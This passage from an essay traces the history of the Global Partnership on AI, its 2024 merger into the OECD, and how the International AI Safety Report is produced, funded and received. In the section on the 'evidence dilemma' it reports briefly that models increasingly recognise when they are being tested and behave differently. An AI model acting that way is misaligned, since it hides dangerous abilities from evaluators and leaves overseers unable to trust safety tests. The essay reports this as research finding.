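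Chinese surveillance was not new in 2020, so it can't fully explain why the United States changed its mind when it did. According to WIC News' *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020), Kratsios also credited a year of negotiations and changes in the group's scope. Holding the G7 presidency may also have mattered, since it gave the administration a launch to host. Most likely, China gave Washington a reason to want a group of democracies, and the narrower scope made this one acceptable.

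The United States did well out of the talks, but it is hard to say which terms it won and which the founders would have chosen anyway. Brookings attributes the change of name to the Trump administration, which wanted no association with the IPCC or climate change. That is plausible, especially as the two bodies' names were even more alike in French: the panel was the *Groupe international d'experts en intelligence artificielle*, according to the Government of Canada's *Le gouvernement du Canada et le gouvernement du Québec annoncent la création*, and the IPCC is the *Groupe d'experts intergouvernemental sur l'évolution du climat*. But Brookings says that American membership led to the new name, and the G7 leaders were using it nine months before the United States joined. The same article also dates the Canadian and French G7 presidencies a year too early, so its chronology is shaky. If the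 name was a concession, Canada and France made it before getting anything in return. They also had their own reason to drop "panel", because by then they were planning something quite unlike the IPCC.

Brookings also reports that the United States supported putting the secretariat at the OECD and suggested the OECD's AI principles as the Partnership's foundation. The United States had already adopted those principles in May 2019, along with 41 other countries, so joining on that basis committed it to nothing new. As an OECD member, it also had a say in running the host organisation. Canada and France gave up some independence by accepting this arrangement, but gained a legal home and an administration they would otherwise have had to build.

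### The terms at launch

The Partnership launched on 15 June 2020 with 15 founding members: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the UK, the United States and the EU. That was almost ten months after the planned launch in Biarritz, a delay long enough to count as stalling. However, the French foreign ministry dates the official launch to the Paris forum of October 2019.

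| | Mandate, December 2018 | Drafts, May 2019 | Launch, June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | International Panel on AI | International Panel on AI | Global Partnership on AI |
| Output | Reports and assessments at members' request | Reports on AI developments and particular issues | Research and practical projects |
| Principles | Human rights, inclusion, diversity, innovation and growth | Ten values of its own | OECD Recommendation on AI |
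| Secretariat | Not mentioned | Its own | At the OECD |
| What governments owe the findings | Not mentioned | To "consider and advance" them | Not mentioned |

The change in output matters more than the change of name. In the UK Government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the founders undertook to "bridge the gap between theory and practice" by supporting research and applied work, but they promised no reports or assessments. The Partnership was free to write them, and later did, but a government that wanted a regular account of what scientists knew about AI could no longer cite a clause requiring one.

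When the partnership launched, its experts were to work in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The Montreal centre would support the first two and the Paris centre the others, according to the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. The experts would also look at how AI could help with COVID-19, and Canada would host their first plenary in December.

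It was less clear who would set the agenda. A council of ministers made the final decision on all major matters, including membership, according to India Education Diary's *UNESCO joins Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence as observer*. But the council did not meet until 4 December 2020, after the experts had begun work, and Macron thanked them that week for starting immediately. Ghallab had expected the Paris forum's recommendations to serve as the working groups' first agenda. There was also a steering committee, and the two centres were to support the projects and plan the experts' plenary. The founders' statement does not explain who would settle disagreements among these groups.

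The founders said nothing about funding. Canada and Quebec were paying for the Montreal centre, and France was setting up the one in Paris. But the OECD announced on launch day that the terms for hosting the secretariat were still a few days from being final (OECD, 2020). According to Brookings, prospective members had come to expect that any contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. This made joining easy but left the Partnership without a dependable income.

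The worst ambiguity was over whether the Partnership could give policy advice. Kratsios had ruled out a body that makes policy, but many bodies recommend policy without making it, and the founders' statement neither allows nor forbids recommendations. It does task the Partnership with guiding "the responsible development and use of AI", which an expert could easily read as an invitation to recommend policy. A Global Government Forum article reported both Kratsios's assurance and that the Partnership would "provide recommendations on the use of AI". Experts joined believing they would advise on policy, according to Brookings, while the United States and some large European governments had insisted from the start that policy was for governments and that the Partnership's job was to supply practical tools.

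## 2020 to 2026: why the Global Partnership merged into the OECD

The Global Partnership ran as a separate organisation for four years, during which its membership grew from 15 to 29, with Argentina, Brazil and Senegal among the newcomers. In December 2023 its ministers promised to strengthen its "unique and independent identity". Seven months later, in GPAI (2024), they referred back to that promise and announced that the Partnership would combine with the OECD's work on AI.

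### How the Partnership worked

In IGF's *Open Forum #111 GPAI* (2023), a session at a UN conference on internet governance, a speaker from the Partnership said it had "a very elaborate governance". Ministers met once a year to admit members and choose themes. An Executive Council of officials from every member government met three times a year and approved projects and budgets. A steering committee of six government and six expert representatives prepared the decisions. About 150 experts formed the Multistakeholder Expert Group and did most of their work in the four working groups set up at the launch.

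A secretariat at the OECD served the governments, while the Montreal and Paris centres served the experts. A third centre, in Tokyo, came later. The speaker in October 2023 still counted two centres, while the *Activity Report* (2025) from CEIMIA, the Montreal centre, lists three for the year to March 2024. Even without Tokyo, there were eleven bodies for 150 part-time volunteers.

Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), which members approved in revised form in Tokyo in November 2022, each government could nominate up to three experts, other people could apply for themselves, and the Executive Council made all the appointments. Experts served three-year terms as individuals, without pay. In 2023, 56% of them came from science, 21% from industry and 2% from trade unions, according to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023). The mix varied a lot between groups. In the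 innovation group, which Paris supported, 18 of the 33 experts came from industry, according to GPAI (2025).

The OECD secretariat had to stay out of the "technical or substantive aspects" of the experts' work. This kept the OECD, which had its own AI programme, from steering the experts. But it also meant that the staff who dealt with governments took no part in the research, and the staff who supported the research worked in other cities, for institutes funded by Canada and France.

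Formally, the Partnership was still partly a scientific panel. The GPAI terms describe it as assessing information about AI's effects "on a comprehensive, objective, open, and transparent basis", which is close to the IPCC's mandate. They also required the experts to write an annual report on important developments in AI, restoring a task that the founders had left out of their 2020 statement. But the 2023 annual report is mostly about the experts' projects, meetings and plans. Its pages on generative AI list questions from governments and give few research findings. A minister would have learned little from it about the strength of the evidence on, say, chatbots and disinformation.

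### One project from start to finish

In 2021 the responsible AI group had two projects, one on climate and one on social media, according to GPAI (2021). The social media experts wanted to study how recommender systems, the software that decides which posts a user sees next, affect users' contact with terrorist and violent extremist material. Outsiders can't easily find this out, because the companies hold the data. So the experts designed a study that they argued would protect both users' rights and companies' trade secrets, and presented it at the Partnership's summit that year.

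GPAI's *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* describes a year spent trying to get one or more companies to pilot the proposal. The Partnership had little to bargain with because it couldn't make a company take part and no law depended on the results.

After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, the project turned to detecting AI-generated content. Its July 2023 report, *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023), argues that a company releasing one of the most advanced general-purpose models should first have to supply a way to detect what the model produces. A teacher could then check whether a chatbot had written an essay, and a social network could check large numbers of suspicious posts.

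By then the 2022 rules applied. The working group proposed its projects for the year, the steering committee put them into a work plan, and the Executive Council approved it. Each project had at least three leaders, who had to show drafts to the steering committee and the Executive Council, but governments could only comment on them. All the project leaders had to approve the final text, and the wider expert group reviewed it before it went to the Council. Every publication carried a notice of whose views it represented.

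Governments chose the projects but left the conclusions to the experts, which gave them more freedom than IPCC authors have over their summary for policymakers. As a result, though, no government had agreed to anything in the report, and any of them could ignore it.

The report also shows how much the two sides disagreed about the Partnership's job. Under the GPAI terms, the Partnership was to concentrate on applying AI rather than on "developing high-level AI norms or policy". Experts could make practical recommendations about how to use AI well. But the report's title proposed a condition on the release of new models, which is a rule for companies that governments would have to pass and enforce.

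Some governments did go in that direction. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Inma Martinez, who chaired the expert group, wrote in the 2023 annual report that members had presented some of their work to the US Congress and the European Commission, and that executive orders and AI directives had incorporated some of it. She doesn't say which work or which orders. The detection report may well have helped, but the idea was already popular. In the month the report came out, seven American AI companies promised the White House that they would develop watermarks or similar methods.

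### What else it produced

The experts counted 18 completed projects in 2023. Some were close to research, such as a technical demonstration of privacy-protecting methods for sharing health data, while others were closer to business advice. The innovation group worked on getting small firms to adopt AI and, with the Max Planck Institute in Munich and Duke University, on standard licences for data and models. The future of work group studied fair working conditions and prepared a project on AI literacy for factory workers. These subjects were sensible, but probably few readers needed all of them.

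Governments did ask for help with one subject, generative AI. Early in 2023 the United States encouraged the expert group to put aside its planned work and look at it quickly. The experts held a town hall with government representatives on 15 May, and a few days later the G7 leaders publicly asked the Partnership to run practical projects for their Hiroshima process, a joint effort to agree guidance for advanced AI. The G7 request is the best evidence that governments wanted something from the Partnership, because seven of them made it in public.

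The Global Partnership was slow to respond to generative AI. Its main new project, on the safety of generative AI, was still waiting for the Council's approval in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out. That same month the British government announced the Safety Report, and its first edition appeared six months later.

In September 2023, after proposing it for years, the Montreal centre held a workshop where experts and officials planned projects together. Eighty people from 18 countries came, rated it nine out of ten on average, and suggested 44 initiatives. The organisers cancelled the session on climate change because too few people signed up, although climate was one of the four priorities that member governments had chosen.

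### The published diagnosis and its author

The fullest published explanation of what went wrong is the Brookings article of September 2024. Its author, Andrew Wyckoff, ran the OECD's directorate for science, technology and innovation for more than a decade, until he retired in July 2023, according to OECD's *Andrew Wyckoff*. According to Brookings' *Andrew Wyckoff*, he also oversaw the creation of the OECD's working party on AI, which the Partnership merged with. He was well placed to see the problems, but he was also comparing his old department with a rival, and found that it had done better.

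Wyckoff's first point is about ownership. Canada and France designed the Partnership so that their own two centres supported all the working groups. Other governments felt that the founders were in control, and neither they nor the OECD had a clear way to contribute.

The rules are less clear about who was in control. Every member had a vote on the Executive Council, a two-thirds majority was enough for most decisions, and the chair rotated, with India holding it in 2024 and Serbia next. The OECD secretariat could attend all Council and steering committee meetings, and the working groups had to invite the OECD to take part. But formal rights count for less when two members pay for the projects, and the 2023 expert report says that Canada and France provided the basic project money. The experts planned 25 projects for 2024, and the 12 new ones needed other funders. Wyckoff therefore seems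 right about who was in control, despite the rules.

Wyckoff's second point is about funding. Members were supposed to fund the secretariat in equal shares, but the contributions were voluntary and governments committed them one year at a time. He says the resulting uncertainty drove staff away. Funding the experts' projects was even harder, because a government can rarely give money to another government's institute. The 2022 terms allowed for a common fund at the secretariat, but members still had to agree on rules for running it. A single member could also block a large outside contribution that a centre had found.

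Wyckoff estimates that a new international body needs at least five to seven million US dollars a year, guaranteed for five years. Just before the merger, each member's share of the secretariat's costs was €54,000. If 29 members had paid in full, that would have raised almost €1.6 million, about a third of his minimum. That excludes funding for the centres. The C$15 million promised to Montreal came to a little over two million US dollars a year, and France was paying for Paris. The Partnership's total funding may not have been far below five million dollars. The problem was that the money was in separate budgets, and the governing council couldn't move it between them.

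The third point, which Wyckoff considers the most fundamental, is that the launch left the disagreement about the Partnership's purpose unsettled. As late as 2022, the experts' annual report had a section of GPAI recommendations for member governments. Wyckoff says the confusion frustrated the experts and left the Partnership with few useful results. Meanwhile the OECD produced a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a project to track AI incidents, and experts who wanted to get something done went there instead.

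In the 2023 report, the experts are proud of their work and mainly ask for closer contact with governments. Martinez explains that the group could react quickly to generative AI because she happened to have a direct relationship with one member government. The steering committee existed to provide that kind of contact, but in this case it came from a personal connection. Her account fits Wyckoff's, though she blames the distance between experts and governments, while he blames the mandate.

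An article published before the merger by CIRSD, a Belgrade think tank, called the Partnership perhaps the AI organisation "with the strongest state-level support". That was fair by number of members. Governments were happy to join because membership cost little and required nothing of them, but this support didn't help much when the Partnership needed a budget.

### The hosting agreement runs out

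The contract under which the OECD hosted the secretariat forced a decision, which none of these problems had done by itself. Only Canada, France and the OECD had signed the contract. Members failed to replace it in 2023, so they extended it by six months, to 30 June 2024, to have time to agree on a lasting arrangement, according to GPAI's June 2024 concept note setting out the merger.

The note doesn't explain why the talks failed. The dispute may have been over money, the OECD's influence or how much say the other 27 members should have. Later changes to the text suggest that at least the last two mattered.

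At the New Delhi summit in December 2023, ministers accepted the chair's proposal for a small working group on the Partnership's future. Eighteen members took part at first, and the group met five times between January and May. Renewing the old arrangement was no longer possible. On 7 March, the group gave the Executive Council two options: keep the Partnership's structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or form a joint body with the OECD and keep the Global Partnership's name. The Council chose the joint body the same day and asked that the plan keep the Partnership's identity and involve the experts and their centres.

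The details took another three months to settle. On 4 June the Council approved a draft on condition that it said more about the centres. One member then asked for clearer wording on the equal standing of all members and on who would oversee the budget. The Council approved the final version on 26 June and sent it to ministers. The plan would count as approved if none of them objected by 28 June, two days before the hosting arrangement expired.

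The case for merging was mostly practical. One secretariat would replace two that overlapped, and members could fund it under the OECD's financial rules instead of a special contract. The 22 OECD countries in the old Partnership would no longer pay a separate €54,000 share, and the other members would pay a lower fee of €20,000.

### What changed for the experts

The merger changed who writes the Partnership's reports and who can stop them.

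| | Under the 2022 terms | Since July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the work | Experts propose projects, Executive Council approves them | Plenary agrees the work programme, with experts' advice |
| Writing a report | Experts in the working groups | OECD secretariat, consulting experts |
| Approving the text | The experts who led the project | Plenary |
| Normal decision rule | Two-thirds majority | Consensus |
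| Secretariat's money | Equal voluntary shares | Mainly the OECD's core budget |

The plenary now has to approve anything that carries the main GPAI brand. Experts and centres can also publish outside the official work programme under a separate "affiliated" brand, with its own logo. They must first tell member governments, which then have three weeks to comment. The plan doesn't mention a veto. The Partnership's budget doesn't pay for affiliated work.

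If Knott's group wanted to publish its report on detection under the main brand today, the secretariat would have to draft it and get it through the plenary without any government objecting. The United States, home to many of the companies that the proposed condition would affect, could block it alone. The group could publish what it liked under the affiliated brand if someone paid for it. The likeliest funders are the three centres, which still get their money from Canada, France and Japan, so the experts' independence from the 46 governments depends on those three continuing to pay.

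A good argument for the new arrangement is that the old reports had little authority because no government backed them. Wyckoff expects the combined body to give experts a direct route into the OECD's policy recommendations, access to most documents, and a chance to argue with officials in person. An expert who wants to change policy may do better with a cautious paper that 46 governments have approved than with a bold one that none has read. But readers who want to know what the evidence shows are worse off, because they can't tell what the governments took out.

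The experts also lost some standing. They used to hold half the seats on a steering committee that decided by vote. The heads of the working groups now sit on a steering group that only prepares decisions, and attend the plenary as observers.

### The Partnership in 2026

The joint plenary met in Paris on 12 and 13 November 2024, according to DeMello's trade report *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge*. India and Slovakia were to share the chair for the rest of that year, India because it chaired the old Partnership and Slovakia because it chaired the OECD's working party on AI. Slovakia became a member only through the merger, as did the 15 other OECD countries that had stayed out of the old Partnership.

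The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* lists 46 member countries, eight of which are outside the OECD. Their dues of €20,000 each total about €160,000 a year, a tenth of what equal shares would have raised before. The United States is still on the list, although it announced its withdrawal from the IPCC and IPBES in January 2026. Membership costs it nothing extra, and it can block any official report it objects to.

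Ministers last met on 20 February 2026, during India's AI summit in New Delhi, in a meeting chaired by Singapore's Josephine Teo and South Korea's Bae Kyunghoon. To join, a country must show a "proactive role in advancing responsible AI, grounded in human rights", and all existing members must agree. Even so, members admitted Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, although the White House had described the partnership in 2020 as a group of democracies. That suggests members now care more about growth than about the original test of shared values.

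GPAI (2026), the summary of that meeting, lists priorities that are mostly things the OECD does, such as tracking national AI policies, collecting live data on computing capacity and investment, and running the system through which companies report on how they follow the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. Members also want a toolkit for governments writing AI policy, more entries in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, and work on AI in agriculture. The item closest to a scientific assessment is "continuing analysis of emerging AI developments", including AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Governments may find this work more useful than many of the old projects, but nobody has asked the Partnership for a regular review of the science.

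The three centres gave ministers an update on pilot projects, competitions and events for young people. When the OECD (2024) announced the merger, it promised the centres "an active role in shaping and advancing" the new partnership's work. They keep a seat on the steering group, but none of the main priorities on the ministers' list is clearly theirs.

### Rescue or absorption

The merger absorbed the Global Partnership's organisation into the OECD, but every member country kept its place, the name survived, and ministers still meet. The Partnership, which had trouble paying its staff before the merger, now has a stable budget and has gained members.

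The Partnership is no longer a separate organisation, however. Its publications used to carry a notice that it was "a separate entity from the OECD". It now follows the OECD's rules of procedure, and its staff are OECD staff. The OECD describes its own website, OECD.AI, as the "primary vector" for putting the AI principles into practice, for the Partnership's members as well as its own. The experts' independent programme of projects lost the most. Their groups merged with the OECD's network of experts, which had a wider reach and was closer to governments.

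The merger let India, Brazil and the Partnership's other members outside the OECD decide on the OECD's AI work programme by consensus with OECD members. In the 2024 declaration, ministers promised three times that everyone would take part on an equal footing. That equality is limited because only OECD members adopt the OECD's overall budget, which ultimately includes the Partnership's.

A more independent Partnership was possible in theory, since the first option of March 2024 would have kept the old structure. But governments would have had to provide a new host, a new legal basis and a budget in less than four months, and they had just spent a year failing to renew an existing contract.

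## 2023 to 2026: the International AI Safety Report

In October 2023, the Global Partnership's members were failing to agree on a new home for its secretariat. That month, Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded the AI companies DeepMind and Inflection, and Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, proposed a new panel that would follow the IPCC's model more closely. Their Financial Times article, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023), came out on 19 October, two weeks before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. They hoped the summit would take up the idea.

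### What the industry proposed

Suleyman and Schmidt thought politicians were about to regulate AI without understanding it. Their International Panel on AI Safety would regularly tell governments which models existed, what those models could do and how they might develop over the next three years. It would do no research and propose no policies, which they thought would keep it impartial and "cheap to run". Computer scientists would lead it, "rather than political appointees or diplomats". They wanted the scientific half of the IPCC without the diplomats, who approve its summaries line by line.

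On 27 October the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published a fuller version with five more signatories, including Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* that the panel cover only safety and security and leave other subjects to other bodies. It would need stable funding and would have to protect trade secrets so that companies felt safe giving it detailed information. It would also have to help create measures of AI's abilities where nobody had agreed on any.

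The signatories postponed the hardest questions, including how to fund the panel in the long term, who would govern it and how to win broad international support.

Suleyman and Amodei ran companies that the panel would have assessed, and the Financial Times article warned against "over-regulation". A panel that only gathers facts suits a company that wants to delay new rules, but it would also have pressed those companies to disclose more than they did. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wanted an IPCC-like body too, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*. Free-market critics disliked the model itself. In *Ex Google CEO’s Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*, James Broughel of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, called Schmidt's idea a "historic mistake" and pointed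 to criticism of the IPCC's own reports.

### What Bletchley commissioned

On 2 November the countries at the summit agreed to support something smaller, a report on the capabilities and risks of "frontier AI", meaning the most advanced models, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Britain, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it.

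The commission kept the focus on safety, the ban on policymaking and the idea that scientists should do the writing, but it did not create an organisation. Governments had no charter, membership rules or shared budget to negotiate, so Bengio could start at once, and his first edition appeared six and a half months later. Canada and France had taken two years to go from announcing the Global Partnership to launching it. The drawback was that the Safety Report had no income beyond what Britain chose to provide, and no arrangement for companies to share what they knew.

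### How an edition is made

A British minister appoints the report's chair. *International Resource* (2025), a procurement notice from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes Bengio as a "direct Ministerial Appointment" and records that the Secretary of State had agreed to extend his term by 12 months for the second edition. The government can't change the report's text, but it decides every year or so whether the report has a chair.

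The chair then settles the scope and picks the writers and senior advisers. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gives him the final decision on who writes and on the text they publish. Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Bengio built up, hires and pays the writers. DSIT gave Mila the contract without competition, arguing that the writers had to be accountable to Bengio and that paying them through his institute made them directly accountable to him.

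Bengio and colleagues name nine secretariat staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and five at Mila. The secretariat recruits, organises meetings, gathers comments and advises the chair on making the text suit policymakers.

For the 2026 edition, 33 people wrote the chapters under Bengio. Outside specialists read early drafts. A combined draft then went to 24 senior advisers, the governments' nominees, about thirty civil-society groups and 18 companies. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but not xAI or any Chinese firm. The writers used the comments they found helpful.

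The nominees sit on an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice for each report. When the British government announced the panel in February 2024, Bengio said the Bletchley countries would "all have a hand in its writing" (UK government, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*). The rules published the same day allowed the nominees only to comment on drafts.

Suppose a draft states that a developer can't recall an open-weight model, which anybody may download and modify, after releasing it. The nominee of a country whose companies publish such models thinks this makes the companies sound reckless and asks for a sentence on how the models help researchers. The writers may add it or reply that the next paragraph already covers the point. If the nominee persists, Bengio and the secretariat look for wording the whole panel can accept, and if they fail, Bengio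 decides. The nominee then sees a near-final version and can have the disagreement recorded in a footnote or an appendix. In an IPCC plenary, the same person could have held up the sentence until somebody changed it.

The drawback of this speed is that no government has approved the report's text. Saudi Arabia has a nominee on the panel, but nobody can cite the Safety Report to the Saudi government as a text it approved, as they can with the IPCC's 2021 summary. The nominees also don't all represent their governments in the same sense. On the list that the UK government published in July 2025, France's nominee coordinated national AI policy and the American nominee was a Commerce Department lawyer, while China's was a professor and Japan's was Sony's chief technology officer. The UK government expects panel members to promote the findings at home as well as review the report.

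### What it costs

Part of the report's cost is public because British departments have to publish their contracts. Mila received £200,000 for the interim and first full reports together, according to DSIT's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). DSIT and Mila signed that contract in August 2024, three months after the interim report came out. The fee rose to £720,000 for the 2026 edition and had to cover designers, proofreaders and copy editors as well as writers. Translation was a separate contract worth up to £62,820, according to the government's procurement database, Contracts Finder (2025).

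That brings the total since 2023 to about £980,000, excluding the pay of the British civil servants and the time of the reviewers. Nine officials working full time for a year might add half a million pounds, though some of them probably had other duties. Even so, the Safety Report has cost far less since it began than the IPCC's proposed budget for 2026 alone. Suleyman and Schmidt were right that such a panel would be cheap, largely because Britain funds it without needing anyone's approval and because it holds no plenaries.

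### The editions

| Edition | Published | Experts | Who nominated panel members | In time for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | 17 May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN | Seoul summit |
| First full report | 29 January 2025 | About 100 | 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Paris summit |
| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | More than 100 | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | New Delhi summit |

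The interim *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, by Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues, covered only general-purpose AI and mostly described how uncertain its future was. It reported that experts disagreed about whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, and that every existing method for checking or reducing the risks had serious limits. The report couldn't tell ministers what was coming, but it was useful for them to hear from 75 experts together that the experts didn't know either.

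The January 2025 report was the broadest. It covered topics from biological attacks and the manipulation of public opinion to copyright, privacy and the environment, according to *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025). Experts disagreed about whether people might lose control of AI, and the report did not resolve the disagreement. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to need attention.

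This edition also had a timing problem. The writers finished on 5 December 2024, and the report came out only eight weeks later. In late December, however, OpenAI released test results for a new model, o3, that were well ahead of anything the report described, and Bengio had to add a note about them at the front. The UK government added translations of the executive summary in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish on 18 February, according to its *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The Paris summit had ended a week earlier.

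Bengio responded to the pace of change by publishing short updates between editions. *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, from the Office of the Chair, announced the first on 15 October 2025. It covered new capabilities and what they meant for the risks. The second, on 25 November, covered how to manage those risks. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* reported that the number of companies with a written framework for handling dangerous capabilities had more than doubled that year, but that nobody could yet show how well the frameworks worked.

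By February 2026 the International AI Safety Report had firmer findings. Several companies had released models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Criminals and state-backed hackers were using AI in real attacks. At least 700 million people used the leading systems every week, but probably fewer than one person in ten did in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

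Bengio and colleagues also found that AI agents could reliably finish some programming jobs that would take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. They expected AI to manage jobs lasting several days by 2030 if the trend held. The report's account of current abilities was badly out of date by autumn, and as of December 2026 the leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

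### The narrower scope of 2026

Bengio dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment from the second edition partly to leave room for the UN panel. In his foreword he gave another reason, that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, at the frontier of what AI can do.

The change also returned the report to its original commission, which the 2025 edition had gone well beyond. The governments at Bletchley had asked about frontier AI, and their declaration separated the "particular safety risks" of the most advanced models from wider concerns such as fairness and privacy.

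The new boundary is a little odd in places. The first risk the report discusses is scams, fraud and sexual images made without consent, though much cheaper and older models can produce those. It also still covers the labour market and effects on human autonomy. It is hard to see why the report includes fake images of a real woman but leaves out a hiring tool that marks women down, other than the need to limit its scope.

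For five months no international assessment covered the missing subjects. The UN panel published a preliminary report in July, and its seven areas included human rights, child safety and environmental effects, according to Xinhua. The division of labour Bengio had in mind therefore came about, and he was well placed to arrange it because he was co-chairing the UN panel by then.

### The evidence dilemma

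The Safety Report's most widely repeated idea is the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. It arises because AI's abilities change within months, while good evidence about the harm they do takes much longer to gather.

In biology, for example, tests might suggest that a new model gives amateurs slightly better instructions for growing a virus. If a government orders companies to remove most biology from their models, and a proper laboratory trial later shows that the amateurs still fail, doctors and researchers have lost a useful tool without any safety benefit. But the trial takes a year, and if the government waits for it, companies release several stronger models in the meantime, some of them open-weight. If the trial then shows that the help was real, the government can't get those models back.

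Governments faced the same problem before AI when they signed the Montreal Protocol, because scientists had not yet settled why a hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica. They began with modest cuts to ozone-depleting chemicals and used the treaty's regular reviews to tighten them as evidence came in. The nearest equivalent in AI is the "if-then" commitment, in which a company promises that if a test shows its model can do some dangerous thing, it will add a stated protection or hold the model back. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks of this general kind in 2025. Most of these promises are voluntary, and nobody can convene the companies to tighten them the way the Montreal Protocol's members meet to tighten theirs.

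An if-then promise also depends on the test, and tests are becoming less reliable. The International AI Safety Report says that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. If so, governments gain less by waiting for evidence, because some of it will be unreliable. This is probably the best argument in the report for acting early, but the report is not allowed to recommend policy and leaves readers to draw that conclusion.

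Describing the dilemma as a choice between a wasteful rule and an irreversible harm makes the rule sound like the lesser mistake. Someone who thinks the severe harms are very unlikely would put more weight on what people lose when governments restrict a useful technology for years. The dilemma explains well why governments find the decision hard, but it doesn't settle what they should do, because experts disagree about how likely the harms are.

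### The United States drops out

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 countries behind the report, the same ones as in July 2025 except for the United States. When the report came out, Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to endorse the final version.

The US government has given no public reason, and the Commerce Department, which had supplied the American nominee, did not answer reporters' questions. The administration may have objected to the report's content, or it may have been leaving international projects in general. The timing fits the second explanation, since Trump had ordered withdrawal from the IPCC and dozens of other organisations four weeks before publication, and the United States completed its exit from the World Health Organization that same month.

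On the other hand, the Americans stayed long enough to read and comment on drafts, which is strange for a government that objected to the whole exercise. If they disliked the content, it was probably not the material on bias or the environment, two subjects the Trump administration has attacked elsewhere, because the 2026 edition had already dropped both. That leaves the treatment of frontier risks, which American companies do most to create. But nobody outside the government knows why they didn't sign, and an official may simply have seen no benefit in it.

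The US government's refusal to back the report changed very little of the text, because a government that objected could do no more than withdraw. American scientists continued to write the report and American companies continued to review it. Bengio said the loss of US support was a pity mainly because it weakened the consensus.

The loss of the American nominee makes the report less relevant. A study of frontier AI is most useful to governments that can regulate the companies building it, and most of those companies are American. The nominees of China, France, Britain and South Korea stayed, but if every remaining country acted on the findings, they would still be regulating mostly foreign models.

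### One sponsor, one chair

The Safety Report's ties to the British government could give readers reason to distrust it. Britain appoints the chair, houses most of the secretariat, pays for the writing and owns the copyright. The UK government's official citation for the 2025 edition includes a departmental report number. Bengio, the chair, also sits on the advisory board of the UK AI Security Institute, which hosts the secretariat.

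The same institute may help to explain the narrower scope. In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute and announced that it would no longer work on bias. A year later the Safety Report dropped bias too. Bengio's stated reasons are enough to explain the change, and nothing public suggests that ministers or the institute asked for it. But because the report has a single sponsor, outsiders can't rule that out.

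The British government says that neither governments nor companies influenced the content, and its behaviour partly supports this. Rishi Sunak's Conservatives commissioned the report, and the Labour government that replaced them in July 2024 kept the chair and then more than tripled the fee. China has supplied a nominee throughout, which it would be unlikely to have done if it saw the report as a British policy paper. The British government also gave someone else control of the wording, which would have been unwise if it hoped to use the report for its own ends.

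Critics have also targeted Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report. In October 2023, days before his appointment, he and Geoffrey Hinton published a paper urging large technology companies to spend a third of their AI budgets on managing risk, as VentureBeat reported. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with both of them, did not think the risks were so urgent. Bengio has since founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build safer AI. An IPCC chair also has opinions, but a plenary elects the chair and has to approve the summary, whereas Bengio chooses who works on the report, what it covers and its final wording.

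Bengio has appointed people with a wider range of views than a campaigner might. The writers of the 2026 edition include Sayash Kapoor, and the senior advisers include Arvind Narayanan. The two Princeton researchers wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book attacking exaggerated claims about AI. Hinton and Stuart Russell, who are among the most worried about AI, are also senior advisers. Appointing sceptics doesn't prove that Bengio listened to them, but they could have resigned or complained in public if he hadn't, and Kapoor has worked on both full editions.

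The report's forecasts are a better check for bias than the names attached to it. If Bengio's worries had biased the report, one would expect it to exaggerate how fast AI was improving. So far it has underestimated the pace. One edition forecast that models would do programming jobs lasting several days by 2030, and within ten months they were doing day-long ones. This doesn't show whether the report is right about the risks, where there is much less evidence to check it against.

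Of the 33 people who wrote the 2026 edition, only Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, lists an employer clearly outside Europe and North America. Nominees from Kenya, Chile, Indonesia and elsewhere read the draft, and two of the senior advisers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. But the questions were already fixed by the time there was a draft to read. The IPCC asks its working groups to spread authors across regions for this reason. The Safety Report was able to start quickly partly because it did not do this.

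### Which risks, and how much agreement

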